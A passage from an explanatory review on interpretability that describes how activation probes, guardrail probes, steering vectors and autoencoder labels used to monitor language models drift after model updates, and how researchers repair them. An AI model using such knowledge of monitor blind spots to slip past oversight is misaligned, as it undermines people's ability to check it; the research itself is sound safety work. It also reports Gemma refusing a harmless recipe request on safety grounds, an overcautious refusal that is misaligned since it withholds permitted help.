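### When the concept changes instead

Suppose the "deception" feature discussed earlier, which fires on both lies and harmless fiction, changes with further training so that its old direction represents only fiction. A researcher tests the old probe on 100 passages labelled "deception", of which 80 are fiction and 20 are lies. The probe used to detect all 100, and its detection rate falls only to 80% even though it now misses every lie.

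An overall score can hide this kind of change, so researchers need to test different kinds of example separately.

| Change | What happens to the old label | What tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| The direction turns | It works less well everywhere | Scores fall for all kinds of example, and a retrained probe recovers |
| The concept splits | It follows one half | Scores fall for lies but not for fiction |
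| Two concepts merge | "Caterpillar" also fires on butterflies | False alarms come mainly from one neighbouring concept |
| The concept moves | "Whale" still works, but "fish" no longer covers whales | The "fish" score falls for whales alone, and the model draws different conclusions about them |

Retraining the probe cannot show which of these happened. If a model has split its "dog" concept into separate concepts for dogs and wolves, a probe trained on the old labels can still learn "dog or wolf" and score perfectly. Natural latents give a reason to expect such a definition to exist for some concepts, but it would be the researcher's grouping rather than the model's.

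### How well probes survive updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models and kept the probes unchanged while the models went through twelve kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, drops this large were most common for personal information (57% of cases) and least common for refusal (8%).

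These results look worse than Tsatsos's, even though Tsatsos studied larger changes to the models. The methods may explain some of the difference. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, whereas Duan used six fixed layers and only the final token's activations.

Most of the probe failures Duan found were easy to repair. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

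Duan concludes that the information had moved rather than disappeared. The evidence for this is good, but it concerns distinctions that people chose in advance, so it doesn't show that the models still grouped things the same way.

Another approach is to build probes that are less sensitive to shifts in the model's representations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used probes anchored to a set of reference examples. After small updates to Qwen2.5-7B, these probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average, while ordinary probes lost 8.1 points after one of the updates.

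After a model update, a probe can still rank examples correctly but raise too many or too few alarms at its old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the false-alarm rate in 18 comparisons before and after public model updates. The rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC, which measures ranking, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

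If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts shift by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Shire and Kim found that Duan's kind of map preserved the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate wrong. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the rate in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study.

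A label can also be partly wrong from the start. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. "Sounds harmful" would have been a more accurate label for part of what they detected.

Evidence on probes during continued training is mixed. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and a linear map restored them in all nine cases. But *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe trained at step 200,000 of pretraining still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The second paper's probes predict benchmark performance rather than detect a named concept, so the two studies don't establish how long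 a label generally stays accurate.

### Steering directions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning, then swapped them between related models. Vectors from three base models gave the corresponding chat models 94%, 55% and 74% of the improvement from the chat models' own vectors. Vectors from the chat models gave the base models only 38%, 36% and 28% of the improvement from the base models' own vectors. Vectors from a mathematics model made one chat model worse.

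Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so researchers need a map between them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why probes and steering directions need different maps. Suppose model B stores model A's activation (*x*, *y*) as (2*x*, *y*). A steering step of (1, 0) in A becomes (2, 0) in B. But a probe that computes *x* + *y* in A has to halve B's first number to get the same score, so its weights change from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). Mapping the probe like a steering step would give weights of (2, 1), which compute 4*x* + *y* instead of *x* + *y*.

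With a suitable map between them, a direction from one model can steer another of a very different size. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it to shorten the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion. The researchers had to tune its strength for each model. Even when a direction has a similar effect in two models, they may represent the concept differently.

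Researchers often assume that the names given to a sparse autoencoder's features on a base model still apply after the model is fine-tuned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an autoencoder with about 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to study fine-tuned versions. The earliest tests of this practice, in 2024, gave it some support. Tsatsos recounts that an autoencoder trained on a base Mistral model preserved nearly all of the chat model's ability to predict text, but the same approach worked poorly for a Gemma model.

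Tsatsos also describes a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues, who found that base autoencoders reconstructed chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse. The features remained relevant but fired in different patterns. Because a feature's label describes when it fires, a reused label can be inaccurate even when reconstruction is good.

### New words for machine concepts

A better probe will not supply a name for a model's concept that has no human equivalent. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, arguing that familiar labels encourage people to overlook differences between the model's concepts and their own. Calling a neuron the "sentiment neuron" suggests that it represents what people mean by sentiment, while an invented word would remind them to check what it represents.

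One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the word comes to stand for the difference between them. People can then use the word in ordinary sentences.

In two of their three experiments, they taught Google's Gemma model a new word for a human concept. One word made Gemma much better at writing responses of a requested length, and the other made its responses more varied. Without the second word, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses have a 69% chance, and the new word brought Gemma much closer to that.

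The third experiment instead used a word for responses that Gemma itself rates as good. On a five-point scale, Gemma gave an average of 3.8 to responses written to be extremely "good" in this sense and 3.2 to those written to be extremely "not good". When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it tends to give refusals. The word therefore revealed something about how Gemma rates responses, but the difference in scores is small, and people could have described this finding in ordinary English.

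That is also an objection to the whole proposal, since a long enough description might replace any new word. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that models have concepts that our existing vocabulary can't express.

Chess provides better evidence. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people but that they might be able to learn. The researchers taught these concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. The players first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

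People can evidently learn something from AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. But only four players took part, and practice with similar positions might explain some of their improvement. Finding AlphaZero's moves more often also doesn't prove that a player has learned its concept. Such teaching is unusually easy to test in chess because a strong program can evaluate each move. Nobody has an equivalent test for a language model's concept of a promise, for example.

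New words may not stay accurate any longer than old ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained their word, a list of numbers, to work with one fixed version of Gemma. Further training could change how the model responds to it, just as it can make a probe inaccurate. The word's meaning would then differ from the one people had learned.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, need no fixed list of labels. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The score is

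variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are average squared distances. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have already been useful during training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

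However, the descriptions can include false details. They usually get the general theme right, but for a text about a dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. Editing a description is also an unreliable way to change what the model does. When the researchers replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", the change worked about half the time.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meaning. If both copies used "deception" in the same unusual sense, the second could still recover the activation. The tool is also trained on a particular model and can work less well on others. *VERS* used linear maps to apply a tool trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model to two larger ones, and the variance explained fell from 0.632 to between 0.334 and 0.386.

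Despite these limits, demand for ways to read activations is growing. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on current safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Comparing the remedies

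| Remedy | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Refit labels at each checkpoint | Labelled examples, or activations from both versions on the same texts; a new threshold each time | It can recover a human category that the model no longer uses |
| Track features continuously | Many saved checkpoints and a large crosscoder | It shows that features changed, but not what to call the new ones |
| Extend the human vocabulary | Time for people to learn each concept, and new tests after each update | It cannot reach concepts that people are unable to learn |

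Refitting needs the fewest resources of these options and should catch most of the failures that Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim measured. Researchers can reduce its main weakness by scoring each kind of example separately and checking what the model does when they edit the feature.

Tracking is better at finding splits and mergers, but it can also create false ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives the penalty for a crosscoder shared by a base model and a chat model:

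penalty = μ × sum of *f* × (length of *d* in the base model + length of *d* in the chat model)

Here *f* is a feature's strength, *d* is its direction and μ sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature contributes only a little to the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's base-model direction to zero. The concept then looks as if chat training had created it.

Extending the vocabulary makes most sense when refitting keeps failing and the same unexplained feature appears in repeated runs. It also assumes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, that people can understand what such networks learn. *Constituting What Counts* proposes instead that people decide which things count as objects and the AI system works out the events and processes that involve them. This would keep the basic categories in human terms, but a model restricted to them could miss a useful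 distinction that people have never made.
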